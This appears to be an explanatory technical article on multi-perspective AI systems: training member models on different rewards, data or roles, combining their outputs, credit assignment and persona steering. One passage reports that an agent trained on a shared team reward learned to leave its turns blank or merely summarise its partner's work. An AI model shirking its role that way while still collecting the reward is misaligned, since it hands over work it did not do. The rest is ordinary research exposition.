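# Multi-perspective AI systems: training models with different objectives and coordinating their outputs

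## The parts of a multi-perspective AI system

A multi-perspective AI system gives the same question to several language models, or to several personas of one language model, and then combines their outputs. A persona is a character or viewpoint that a model takes on because of its instructions, its training or a direct adjustment of its internal activity. The models or personas are the system's members. Designers make the members differ, hoping that the combination will answer more accurately than one model would, cover a wider range of human opinion, or catch mistakes that one model would miss.

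The field began with two proposals, both called debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two agents to argue before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems whose work they could not assess unaided. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) aimed only for better answers, by having copies of one model read one another's responses and revise their own.

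Anyone who builds a multi-perspective system chooses what makes its members differ and where in the computation to combine their contributions. Builders often change both at once, so they can't tell which change produced a gain. Both choices depend on how language models acquire their behaviour.

### Training stages and adapters

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently and follows instructions poorly. Everything after that is fine-tuning, further training on chosen examples or rewards, and it usually has several stages:

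- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses.
- In preference optimisation, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or a reward model (a model that scores answers) grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the output probabilities away from those of the starting model.

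Two members can share a base model and still be given different objectives in the later stages of training, where the objective is whatever the training rewards. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* that the usual methods for these stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, presume a single correct answer or a single preferred course of action. They propose training a population of models with different capabilities, objectives or preferences. In their experiment on 41 Qwen and Llama models, newer generations improved much more on mathematics, coding and science questions than on tests of coordination. This result is a reason to change the training, but it doesn't show whether a population would do better.

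Giving every member its own full copy of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so designers often train adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA instead and trains only the thin matrices B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with B at 4,096 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,096 adds about 131,000, less than one per cent of that. A server can keep one copy of the original model in memory and swap adapters between requests.

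### Where the differences come from

Models differ most deeply when separate developers build them, because each developer chooses its own pretraining text, architecture and later training. Fine-tuning a shared base model in different ways produces the next deepest differences. Prompting takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, as does steering, which shifts the model's internal activity while it runs. A persona prompt can be a bare role or a whole biography. The examples in *More Is Not More* (2026) range from an elementary school teacher with no further description to a named 34-year-old who teaches in Atlanta. Running one model several times and letting random sampling produce the variety takes the fewest resources. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) uses the term contextual diversity for agents that run on one model, and parametric diversity for agents that run on different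 models.

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. A model's last layer gives each candidate token a score z, and the sampling step makes its probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and 62 per cent at T = 2. Raising the temperature makes the less likely token more probable, but never more probable than the other. This may be why it adds so little variety to a model's ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of idea categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the output was often too garbled to categorise. Some recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, don't let users set the temperature.

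Separately trained adapters scored higher than different prompts or random sampling in *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues, 2026). The study kept the number of model calls at three and varied the two design choices separately. The models labelled the emotions in short texts in nine languages and were scored by Macro-F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 100. With a majority vote over three calls to Qwen2.5-14B, random sampling scored 40.66, three different prompts 40.71 and three separately trained adapters 52.83. On Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 44.55, 45.09 and 52.94.

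Most of the gain came from training on labelled examples, which made each member better, and only a little came from differences between the members. In a control experiment on Qwen, one shared adapter sampled three times reached 50.04. Using three specialist adapters at the same temperature added 1.53 points, and lowering the temperature added the final 1.26. On Llama, using specialists added 0.75 points. Any comparison of trained members with prompted ones needs this control to separate the effect of training from that of diversity.

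In *MoCo*, a software library for combining models, Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared pools of eight members that contained one model eight times, two models four times each, four models twice each, or eight distinct models. Performance rose with the number of distinct models. A pool of eight distinct models is also more likely to contain a strong one, so better members may account for part of the effect here too.

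### Where the outputs meet

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, sort the methods of combination by how much access they need to the models:

- At the API level, a router picks which model answers, and nothing needs to pass between the models.
- At the text level, models exchange or pool written output.
- At the logit level, a procedure does arithmetic on the models' next-token scores (logits) before choosing each token.
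- At the weight level, designers merge the models themselves, or modules of them.

The text level covers two arrangements. In one, the members write their answers independently, and an aggregator (a rule or a model) turns the finished answers into one output. In the other, the members converse, so each answer after the first round depends on the others. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) instead divides the field by whether models are combined before, during or after they generate text.

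Models must have more in common to be combined at a deeper level. Most methods that combine weights require the same architecture, and averaging token probabilities requires the same token vocabulary. Combining finished text requires neither, so systems built from rival companies' models nearly always combine text.

The two design choices also affect each other. In the emotion experiment, Shernazarov and colleagues compared the parallel vote with a chain in which each call reads the earlier outputs and revises them. On Qwen, the chain did better than the vote by 3.22 points for sampled members and 4.36 for prompted ones, but worse by 2.83 for trained adapters, where later calls overwrote correct early labels. On Llama, the trained adapters did about equally well either way. Taking the most confident member's output instead of the majority's raised the prompted Qwen members' score from 40.71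 to 45.12, so the prompts had produced useful differences that the majority vote discarded.

### A patient's question

For example, a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The system has three members, each a LoRA adapter on the same base model. The first received rewards for medical accuracy, the second for caution and the third for plain language. The first answers that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and that paracetamol is the usual alternative, though several days of regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. The second recommends calling a pharmacist before taking anything and lists the signs of internal bleeding. The third writes, "No, the two drugs together can make you bleed. A pharmacist can suggest something else."

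The designers could have produced the differences in other ways. If they had sampled one model three times, the patient would probably get the same advice in three phrasings. Prompts would shift the emphasis as the adapters do, perhaps less reliably, and any fact missing from the model would still be missing. The same problem appeared in the emotion experiment, where both the sampled and the prompted systems returned no emotion for roughly 97 per cent of the texts in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that Qwen handles badly. Three models from three developers might fill gaps in one another's knowledge of pharmacology, but the designers would have less control over which model is the cautious one.

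What the patient sees depends on the stage at which the system combines the perspectives. Averaging the three adapters produces one model, which writes one answer using the compute of a single model. The designers set the balance between accuracy and caution before the patient asks anything, and nobody can inspect disagreements between the adapters.

Suppose instead that the system averages next-token probabilities, and the text so far is "You should". The three members give "avoid" probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and "ask" probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The averages are 0.50 and 0.33, so "avoid" is the likelier continuation, and all three members then compute probabilities for the token after it. A related method switches between models instead of blending them. In *Enhancing LLM collaboration for smarter, more efficient solutions*, Shipps describes Co-LLM, an MIT algorithm in which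 a general-purpose model starts the reply and calls on an expert model for certain words. In this example, those would be the drug names and the interaction between them. Working with probabilities can also use far fewer tokens than exchanging text. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) reports a reduction of over 97 per cent on four sets of exam questions, one of them medical. An open reply to a patient is harder than an exam question, because the models have no short list of options to choose from.

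Once the members have finished their answers, the designers can combine them by vote or have a model write a synthesis, as some commercial products that query several models do. A vote on whether ibuprofen is safe would be three to none against, but the result would omit the warning about paracetamol because only one member gave it. A synthesis can open with the plain "no", keep that warning and end with the signs of bleeding, provided the model writing it identifies the details that matter.

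In a conversation, the members read one another's drafts before they answer again. The accurate member may add the list of warning signs to its answer, but it may also drop its remark about paracetamol because neither of the others mentioned it. In a debate, the members would either work towards one shared answer or argue opposite sides before a judge.

A router would send the question to one member only, and this patient would get one perspective.

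### Different wording, different views, different errors

The three replies to the patient differ, but texts can differ in several ways, which researchers often measure with a single tool. This is usually an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the study that made this measurement prominent, collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them this way.

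*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between responses from the same model, 0.750 between responses from different models and 0.657 between human responses. By this measure, switching models produces more variety than resampling one model, but still less than human responses show. The absolute numbers are somewhat suspect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study compared its figures with responses to unrelated prompts, and that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after a fairer comparison. Any three replies about warfarin and ibuprofen will have much in common, and a reply that calls the combination safe might score close to one that calls it dangerous.

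Differences in wording are the easiest to produce, since sampling temperature alone is enough. Differences in view come from judgement or values, such as whether a patient in severe pain should accept a small risk of bleeding, and members can hold different views without any of them being mistaken. Members differ in their errors when they get different questions wrong, or get the same question wrong in different directions.

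Differences in meaning between models' responses are poor evidence that the models make different errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much 38 models' open-ended responses differed, and then how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, corrected for chance. Shared error was nearly the same for the pairs with the most similar meanings (0.141) and the least similar (0.139). A measure based on file compression, which detects shared patterns in the order of characters, was a better predictor. Shared error fell from 0.167 for its closest pairs to 0.086 for its most distant. The study is observational and did not test whether choosing distant models improves a combined system.

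To improve accuracy, a multi-perspective system needs competent models whose errors differ, because voting or synthesis can only correct a mistake that at least one model avoids. Using models from different developers only partly achieves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often agree even when both are wrong. This agreement is higher when the models share a developer or an architecture, and also when both are accurate overall.

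A system meant to cover a range of viewpoints needs outputs that express different views and a way of combining them that preserves those differences, which a majority vote would not do. A model used to check another model's work can be weaker overall, but it needs to make different mistakes from the model it checks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) places debate within scalable oversight, the attempt to let a less capable evaluator supervise a more capable model.

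The medical system meets some of these standards better than others. Its cautious member and its accurate member weigh risk differently, so the system covers some range of views. Its plain-language member differs mainly in wording, which helps patients understand the reply but makes that member's agreement weak evidence that the reply is correct. All three are built on the same base model, so a gap in that model's knowledge of pharmacology could lead them all to agree on the same wrong answer.

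## Training separate models on different objectives

The three members that answered the patient's question about warfarin and ibuprofen were trained from the same base model on different objectives. Designers can create such members by changing what the training rewards, changing the text each member trains on, or training the members together so that each learns from what the others wrote. All three methods give the members different weights, so their differences no longer depend on a prompt.

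### Different rewards

Suppose a designer trains member i with a reward model r_i, which gives a score r_i(x, y) to answer y on prompt x. The starting model, or reference model, gives that answer with probability π_ref(y|x). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

Σ_y π(y|x) · r_i(x, y) − β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The first sum is the member's average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the member behaves exactly like the reference model and grows as the member's behavior moves away from it. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

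The problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero:

r_i(x, y) − β · (log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0

It follows that log π(y|x) equals log π_ref(y|x) + r_i(x, y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating gives

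π_i(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β)

Each member is therefore the reference model with the probabilities of its answers reweighted. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

For example, suppose the reference model answers the patient directly 70 per cent of the time and refers the patient to a pharmacist 30 per cent of the time. The accurate member's reward is 1 for a direct answer and 0 for a referral, and the cautious member's reward is the reverse. The formula gives these probabilities of a direct answer:

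| β | Accurate member | Cautious member | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.4% | 58.6% | 20.8 |
| 1 | 86.4% | 46.2% | 40.2 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 24.0% | 70.5 |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 1.5% | 98.2 |

At β = 2 the cautious member still answers directly more often than not, because its reward is too weak to outweigh its initial preference. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, two members' odds of giving one answer over another can differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1.

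Rewards also work poorly on answers that the reference model rarely gives. If an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0, its probability rises to less than three in a million at β = 1 and to about 2 per cent at β = 0.1. If the reference probability is exactly zero, no reward can raise it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Language models seldom give any token a probability of zero, but the probability of a whole answer can be so small that training never samples it.

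When two objectives have the same best answer, a low enough β makes the members nearly identical instead of driving them apart. This happens if we add a third answer that recommends paracetamol and also tells the patient to check with a pharmacist. The reference model now gives the direct answer 50 per cent of the time, the referral 30 per cent and the combined answer 20 per cent. The combined answer scores 1 under both objectives. The direct answer scores 0.6 for the accurate member and 0 for the cautious one, while the referral scores 0 and 0.6 respectively. At β = 1, the accurate member answers directly 52 per cent of the time and the cautious one 31 per cent. At β = 0.1, both give the combined answer more than 95 per cent of the time.

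### What happens in practice when β is small

Nobody computes the optimum by listing every possible answer. The model samples some answers, receives a reward and a penalty for each, and adjusts its weights a little, many times over. This process can lose variety that the formula would keep. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contains a proof for a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, two common training algorithms end with all the probability on one answer. (They are REINFORCE and GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.)

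Keeping a small penalty may not prevent this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for any other. The ideal distribution would then cover all valid answers in the same proportions as the base model. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and when β is small, a network that repeats a few valid answers scores better than one that gives a wide range with an occasional mistake. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

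A larger KL penalty can also reduce accuracy. On path-finding tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserved some of the base model's diversity but lowered training accuracy, and that staying close to the base model does more harm when that model is weak. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains small Qwen models on mathematics, reports that raising β to 0.04 delayed collapse but left accuracy well below that of its own method, which varies the prompt templates instead.

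Lowering β can therefore make the members of a multi-perspective system differ more from one another, but it can also leave each member repeating a single answer. That may be acceptable in a system that takes one answer from each member, but not in one that averages the members' probabilities, because a member that puts all its probability on one answer no longer shows how close the alternatives were.

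### Why adapters matter for the cost

A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so six full copies take up 84 gigabytes. If each of the six is instead a LoRA adapter with 0.8 per cent as many weights, the adapters and the one model they share take up less than 15 gigabytes. Adapters save even more memory during training, because common optimisers store two extra numbers for every weight they adjust, and they adjust only the adapters' weights.

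An adapter's thin matrices limit the kind of change it can make, so results from fully fine-tuned members may not apply to adapters. The adapters in the emotion-labelling experiment still learned their task well.

### Different data

A designer who cannot score answers can still make the members differ by training them on different text. In the medical system, one member could train on pharmacology references, another on transcripts from a nurses' advice line and a third on leaflets for patients. Training a member on text from a particular community can likewise give it that community's views. The drawback is that when the training sets do not overlap, each member learns from less of the available text.

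Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, measured this trade-off on two small models, OPT-125M and GPT-2, each with about 125 million weights. They split 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random into equal parts for 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and fine-tuned each copy on its part. The copies then generated continuations, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again as training text for the next round. After every round, they measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

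At the start, when the models had seen only human text, the single model was the best and the group of 16, each trained on 50,000 tokens, did poorly. The single model then got worse quickly as it trained on its own output, while the group of 16 improved. Averaged over ten rounds, four models had the lowest perplexity in both model families. The single model was the best choice only for fewer than four rounds with OPT-125M and fewer than three with GPT-2. The advantage of splitting grew when Hodel and West used models with 350 million weights and more text, and it persisted when they mixed 10 per cent of original text into each round.

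The result supports splitting the data when models will learn from one another's output. It is weaker evidence for multi-perspective systems in general, because Hodel and West averaged the separate models' perplexities and never combined their answers. They also measured diversity by the number of models, without checking how differently the models behaved. Training models on random slices of the same encyclopedia doesn't produce useful specialists. A model trained only on patient leaflets would be a specialist, but it would have the same shortage of data as each of the 16 models.

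Letting the training sets overlap reduces the loss because each model trains on more data, but it also makes the models more similar. In bagging, a standard machine learning method, each model trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the full dataset. A sample as large as the dataset contains about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

### Multiagent finetuning

Members can also write their own training data. A model that trains on its own correct answers usually improves for a round or two and then stops, partly because its answers become more alike. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, tried to prolong the improvement by giving each copy of a model only data that it had helped to produce. Their system starts with six copies of one model, three as generation agents, which write first answers, and three as critic agents, which revise them. Each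 round of training goes as follows:

1. The three generation agents answer a question independently.
2. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer.
3. A majority vote over the revised answers decides which answer counts as correct. The method never uses the true answers.
4. Each generation agent trains on those of its own first answers that match the vote.
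5. Each critic trains on exchanges from its own position that ended in the voted answer. A weight w sets the share of exchanges that began with a wrong answer, and the rest are exchanges in which the answer was right throughout.

For example, suppose the problem is 7 + 5 · 6 + 2 − 3 · 4, which equals 27. Two generation agents answer 27, and the third adds before multiplying and answers 62. After reading the others' answers, all three critics answer 27. The first two generation agents each get their own solution as a training example, and the third gets none. The third critic gets an example of correcting a mistake, and the other two get examples of keeping a right answer.

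An appendix to the paper contains a simple mathematical model of how identical copies could drift into specialities. Each copy has a skill in each of three topics and trains on the questions it gets right, so it practises most what it already does best, and small chance differences grow. Each round multiplies a skill S by 1 + S/T, where T is the sum of the copy's three skills. If chance gives one copy skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the skills are rescaled after each round to keep their total fixed, its best skill rises to 0.42, 0.44 and then 0.47.

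The experiments used 500 training questions and 500 test questions from each of three collections of mathematics problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems from which Subramaniam and colleagues took the three easier levels of five, one round of training gave these accuracies:

| Model | One model, untrained | Debate, untrained | Debate, one model trained | Debate, members trained separately |
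|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 4B | 45.6% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 46.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

The last two columns are the fair comparison, since both involve training and debate. Separate training adds 2.0 to 5.0 points. The standard errors are about 2 points, so no single row is strong evidence, but all four show a gain. In another test on Llama-3, agents prompted with their own identities and role descriptions scored 50.8 per cent, slightly below plain debate.

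More rounds of training widened the gap. Over five rounds, separately trained members improved from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent with Phi-3 and from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent with Mistral, while a single fine-tuned model levelled off after one round and then declined. Subramaniam and colleagues also measured diversity in several ways, including the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, the share of agents outside the majority, and how improbable one agent's responses were under another agent's model. Diversity held steady or rose among separately trained members, depending on the measure, but fell sharply among copies of the single fine-tuned model.

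The members seem to have stayed more varied in how they reach answers than in the answers themselves. The embedding measure covers only responses that agree with the majority, and the selection rule rewards every member for matching the group's vote. When two members make the same mistake and the third is right, the method discards the correct answer. It does nothing to protect the kind of disagreement that would let a vote correct an error.

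The critics also account for much of the gain. Without critic training, separately trained generation agents scored 50.8 per cent on MATH with GPT-3.5, against 56.8 for one shared fine-tuned model, and they were slightly to moderately worse on the other three models. Varied first answers therefore did not help without critics trained to use them. All these models are small or old by current standards, and the method needs a lot of computing power and memory. Subramaniam and colleagues trained all the weights of every open model without adapters, and running the system took 120 to 240 gigabytes of graphics memory.

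### Rewards for a team

In multiagent finetuning, the models first exchange responses, and developers then train them on the best ones. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the models work on a problem together, and developers use rewards to update their weights directly. The rewards may be opposed, as when developers train debaters to defeat each other before a judge. For a cooperative team, the simplest scheme is to give every model the same reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

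A shared reward does not show which model earned it. Suppose one model plans a solution and another carries it out, but the second has learned to ignore the plan. Training reinforces the planner's output when the team succeeds and discourages it when the team fails, regardless of the plan's quality. Over many problems these updates cancel out, so the planner is not trained to write useful plans. In general, a model with little effect on the outcome learns little, while the model that determines the outcome improves because it gets a clear training signal.

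Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a system deserves the reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, traces it to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961. The survey also describes the lazy-agent problem, in which one agent learns a useful behavior and training then discourages a second agent from exploring, because that would disturb the first.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which one agent sets intermediate goals and another does the reasoning. The two share all their weights and differ only in their system prompts. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to what that agent had written and recorded how much the probabilities for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. After training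 with a shared reward, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or summarised what the other had written, and its influence fell. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent after training. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6 per cent.

Part of the laziness came from ReMA's training formula, which divides each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns to stop long conversations from dominating. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both end in a correct answer, each turn in the short one gets half the signal and each turn in the long one gets a quarter. Lazy replies tend to occur in short conversations, so training reinforced them more strongly. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Zhang and colleagues then rewarded agents for steps that changed what came next.

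Role-specific rewards avoid some of this by judging each member on its own job. In *TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a proposer answers and a reviewer judges the answer. With a shared reward, a reviewer that wrongly rejects a correct answer still earns a positive reward if the proposer ignores the rejection. *TRACER* instead gives each member its own reward of +1 or −1, based on whether the proposer's answer or the reviewer's judgement is correct. This requires a separate test of success for each role, which is easy to write for a reviewer but hard for a planner, because a plan can't be checked against a known answer. *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) avoids dividing credit among members by training only the central agent that chooses between their answers.

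*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) compiles 84 works on these systems and related topics. Ten use a shared reward, and 15 combine several kinds of reward. Only one explicitly estimates the credit for an individual message by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Zhang selected the works by hand, so the counts do not cover the whole field.

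### Credit by leaving one role out

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CCPO, a method that credits a whole role for what it adds to the team's reward. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each attempt, the Solver also answers once without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the Solver earned alone.

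Four attempts at one problem might go like this, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team's average reward is 0.75, and the fourth column subtracts it, as GRPO does:

| Attempt | Team's answer | Solver alone | Thinker's signal, shared reward | Thinker's signal, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | +0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | right | wrong | +0.25 | +1 |
| 3 | wrong | right | −0.75 | −1 |
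| 4 | right | right | +0.25 | 0 |

With the shared reward, the Thinker gets the same positive signal in attempts 1, 2 and 4. With CCPO, it gets a positive signal only for attempt 2, where the Solver alone would have failed, and a negative one for attempt 3, where the Solver alone would have succeeded. The full method then rescales these signals. The Solver's contribution can't be measured by removing it, because the team gives no answer without it. Its signal is instead a weighted average of the team's result and its own solo result, with more weight on the team's result if the Thinker has helped in the past.

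The table makes the method appear to assign credit more precisely than it does. The Solver's solo answers are sampled independently, so their pairing with team answers is random. If the Solver's one failure had come in attempt 1, the Thinker would have received credit for a different piece of reasoning. The paper's theorem shows that subtracting an independent solo reward leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged. The subtraction can make the updates less noisy if the solo result is a good enough baseline. However, the theorem compares CCPO with a shared reward that has nothing subtracted, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's average. On this analysis, CCPO may help the Thinker learn faster, but it does little to change the Thinker's incentives.

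The measured gains are consistent with a small effect. With GRPO as the training algorithm, accuracy changed as follows on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems:

| Model for both roles | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
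| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B base | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

The improvements on MATH500 are 5 to 11 questions out of 500. The changes on AMC23 are larger, but each question is worth 2.5 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 12.5 points. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, CCPO lowered OLMo-3-7B's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4 per cent. When the Thinker and the Solver ran on different models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shared reward scored 87.2 per cent and CCPO scored 87.0. Every figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

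A further test removed the Thinker after training with CCPO. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0 to 56.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 53.4 to 52.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.6 to 76.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. The Thinkers therefore contributed to accuracy, but the Solvers reached most of it alone. The experiment did not repeat the removal for teams trained with a shared reward, so it does not show whether CCPO made the Thinker more useful.

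### Rewarding diversity directly

None of the rewards described so far increases when a member differs from the others. Two methods from September 2025 add diversity to the objective. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents Darling, which combines a score for an answer's quality with a score for how much its meaning differs from that of other answers. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, Darling produced better and more novel outputs than training on quality alone. On competition mathematics, it raised both the chance that a single attempt was correct and the chance that at least one of several was.

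*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes the other method, DQO, which measures how spread out a group of answers is. It turns each answer into an embedding, puts the similarities between all pairs into a matrix and takes the determinant. For two answers with cosine similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a pair with similarity 0.96 scores 0.08 and a pair with similarity 0.5 scores 0.75. If any two answers in a group are identical, the determinant is zero. DQO increased diversity in summaries, stories and reasoning tasks without lowering quality.

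Both methods diversify the samples of a single model, and the 2026 work on β and prompt templates also concerns variety within one model. This variety is useful to someone who wants ten ideas from a model, but it doesn't produce one accurate model, one cautious model and one plain-spoken model. It could even make the three models more alike, since models that each cover the whole range of answers resemble one another more than narrow ones do.

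To extend the determinant to several members, a designer could collect one answer from each and reward each member with the determinant for the whole group divided by the determinant without that member's answer. This applies the leave-one-out idea to variety instead of correctness. The ratio is 1 for an answer whose embedding is at right angles to all the others, and 0 for an answer that repeats another member's. The reward would still need a strong quality term, because an unusual wrong answer also increases the spread. Members could also earn the reward while still failing on the same questions, because embeddings capture differences in meaning, which Tieman and Markou found to be a poor guide to whether models share errors.

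### The case for training populations

Hu and colleagues advocate training populations of models, though they concede that with a fixed amount of computation, a single large model is often more efficient. They argue that many deployed systems need planners, executors and critics, and that models trained together can learn both a role and how to work with the other roles. The researchers also argue that a model trained with only one partner may fail with an unfamiliar one, whereas a varied population exposes it to many beliefs, preferences and strategies. They add that some behaviour, such as the formation of norms, appears only when many agents keep adapting to one another.

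These arguments concern how well models work together, and Hu and colleagues did not train a population of models to test them. The closest experiments measure something narrower. Hodel and West held the total amount of text and computation fixed and found that a single model did better at first, but several small models beat it after a few rounds of learning from their own output. Subramaniam and colleagues found that separately trained models kept improving after a single fine-tuned model had stopped, but they trained six models and compared them with one. They did not test whether one model with six times the training budget, or one larger model, would have done better.

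## Producing several personas from one model

Training several models takes data, rewards and computing power for each one, so many designers instead have one model play several personas. They can write each persona into the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged; steer the model towards it, which changes the model's computation; or train it into an adapter, which changes the model's weights.

### Personas in the prompt

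A persona prompt such as "You are a cautious pharmacist" adds only a few tokens, and designers can change it with every request. Such prompts work well in simple tests. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B to show 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the responses showed them, from 0 to 100. Personality traits averaged 87.9, archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates 88.7, and public figures such as Marie Curie 89.1.

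A prompted persona competes with the model's trained default, the helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) observed that models told to act as a lawyer or a researcher typically still described themselves as AI. Qwen 3 32B, told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. This hardly matters to someone who only wants economic advice, but it matters more if the persona has to keep an economist's priorities when a user or another member of the system pushes back.

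### Steering the model's activations

Each layer of a language model reads a vector of numbers for every token and adds its own output to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and in Llama 3.1 8B it holds 4,096 numbers. Activation steering adds a further vector at a chosen layer, so the model computes everything afterwards from a shifted state. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, a way of computing the added vector from a written description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the procedure:

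1. A language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. The target model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The researchers record the residual stream at one layer and average it over the tokens of each response.
4. They subtract the mean for the trait-suppressing responses from the mean for the trait-showing ones. The difference is the persona vector v.

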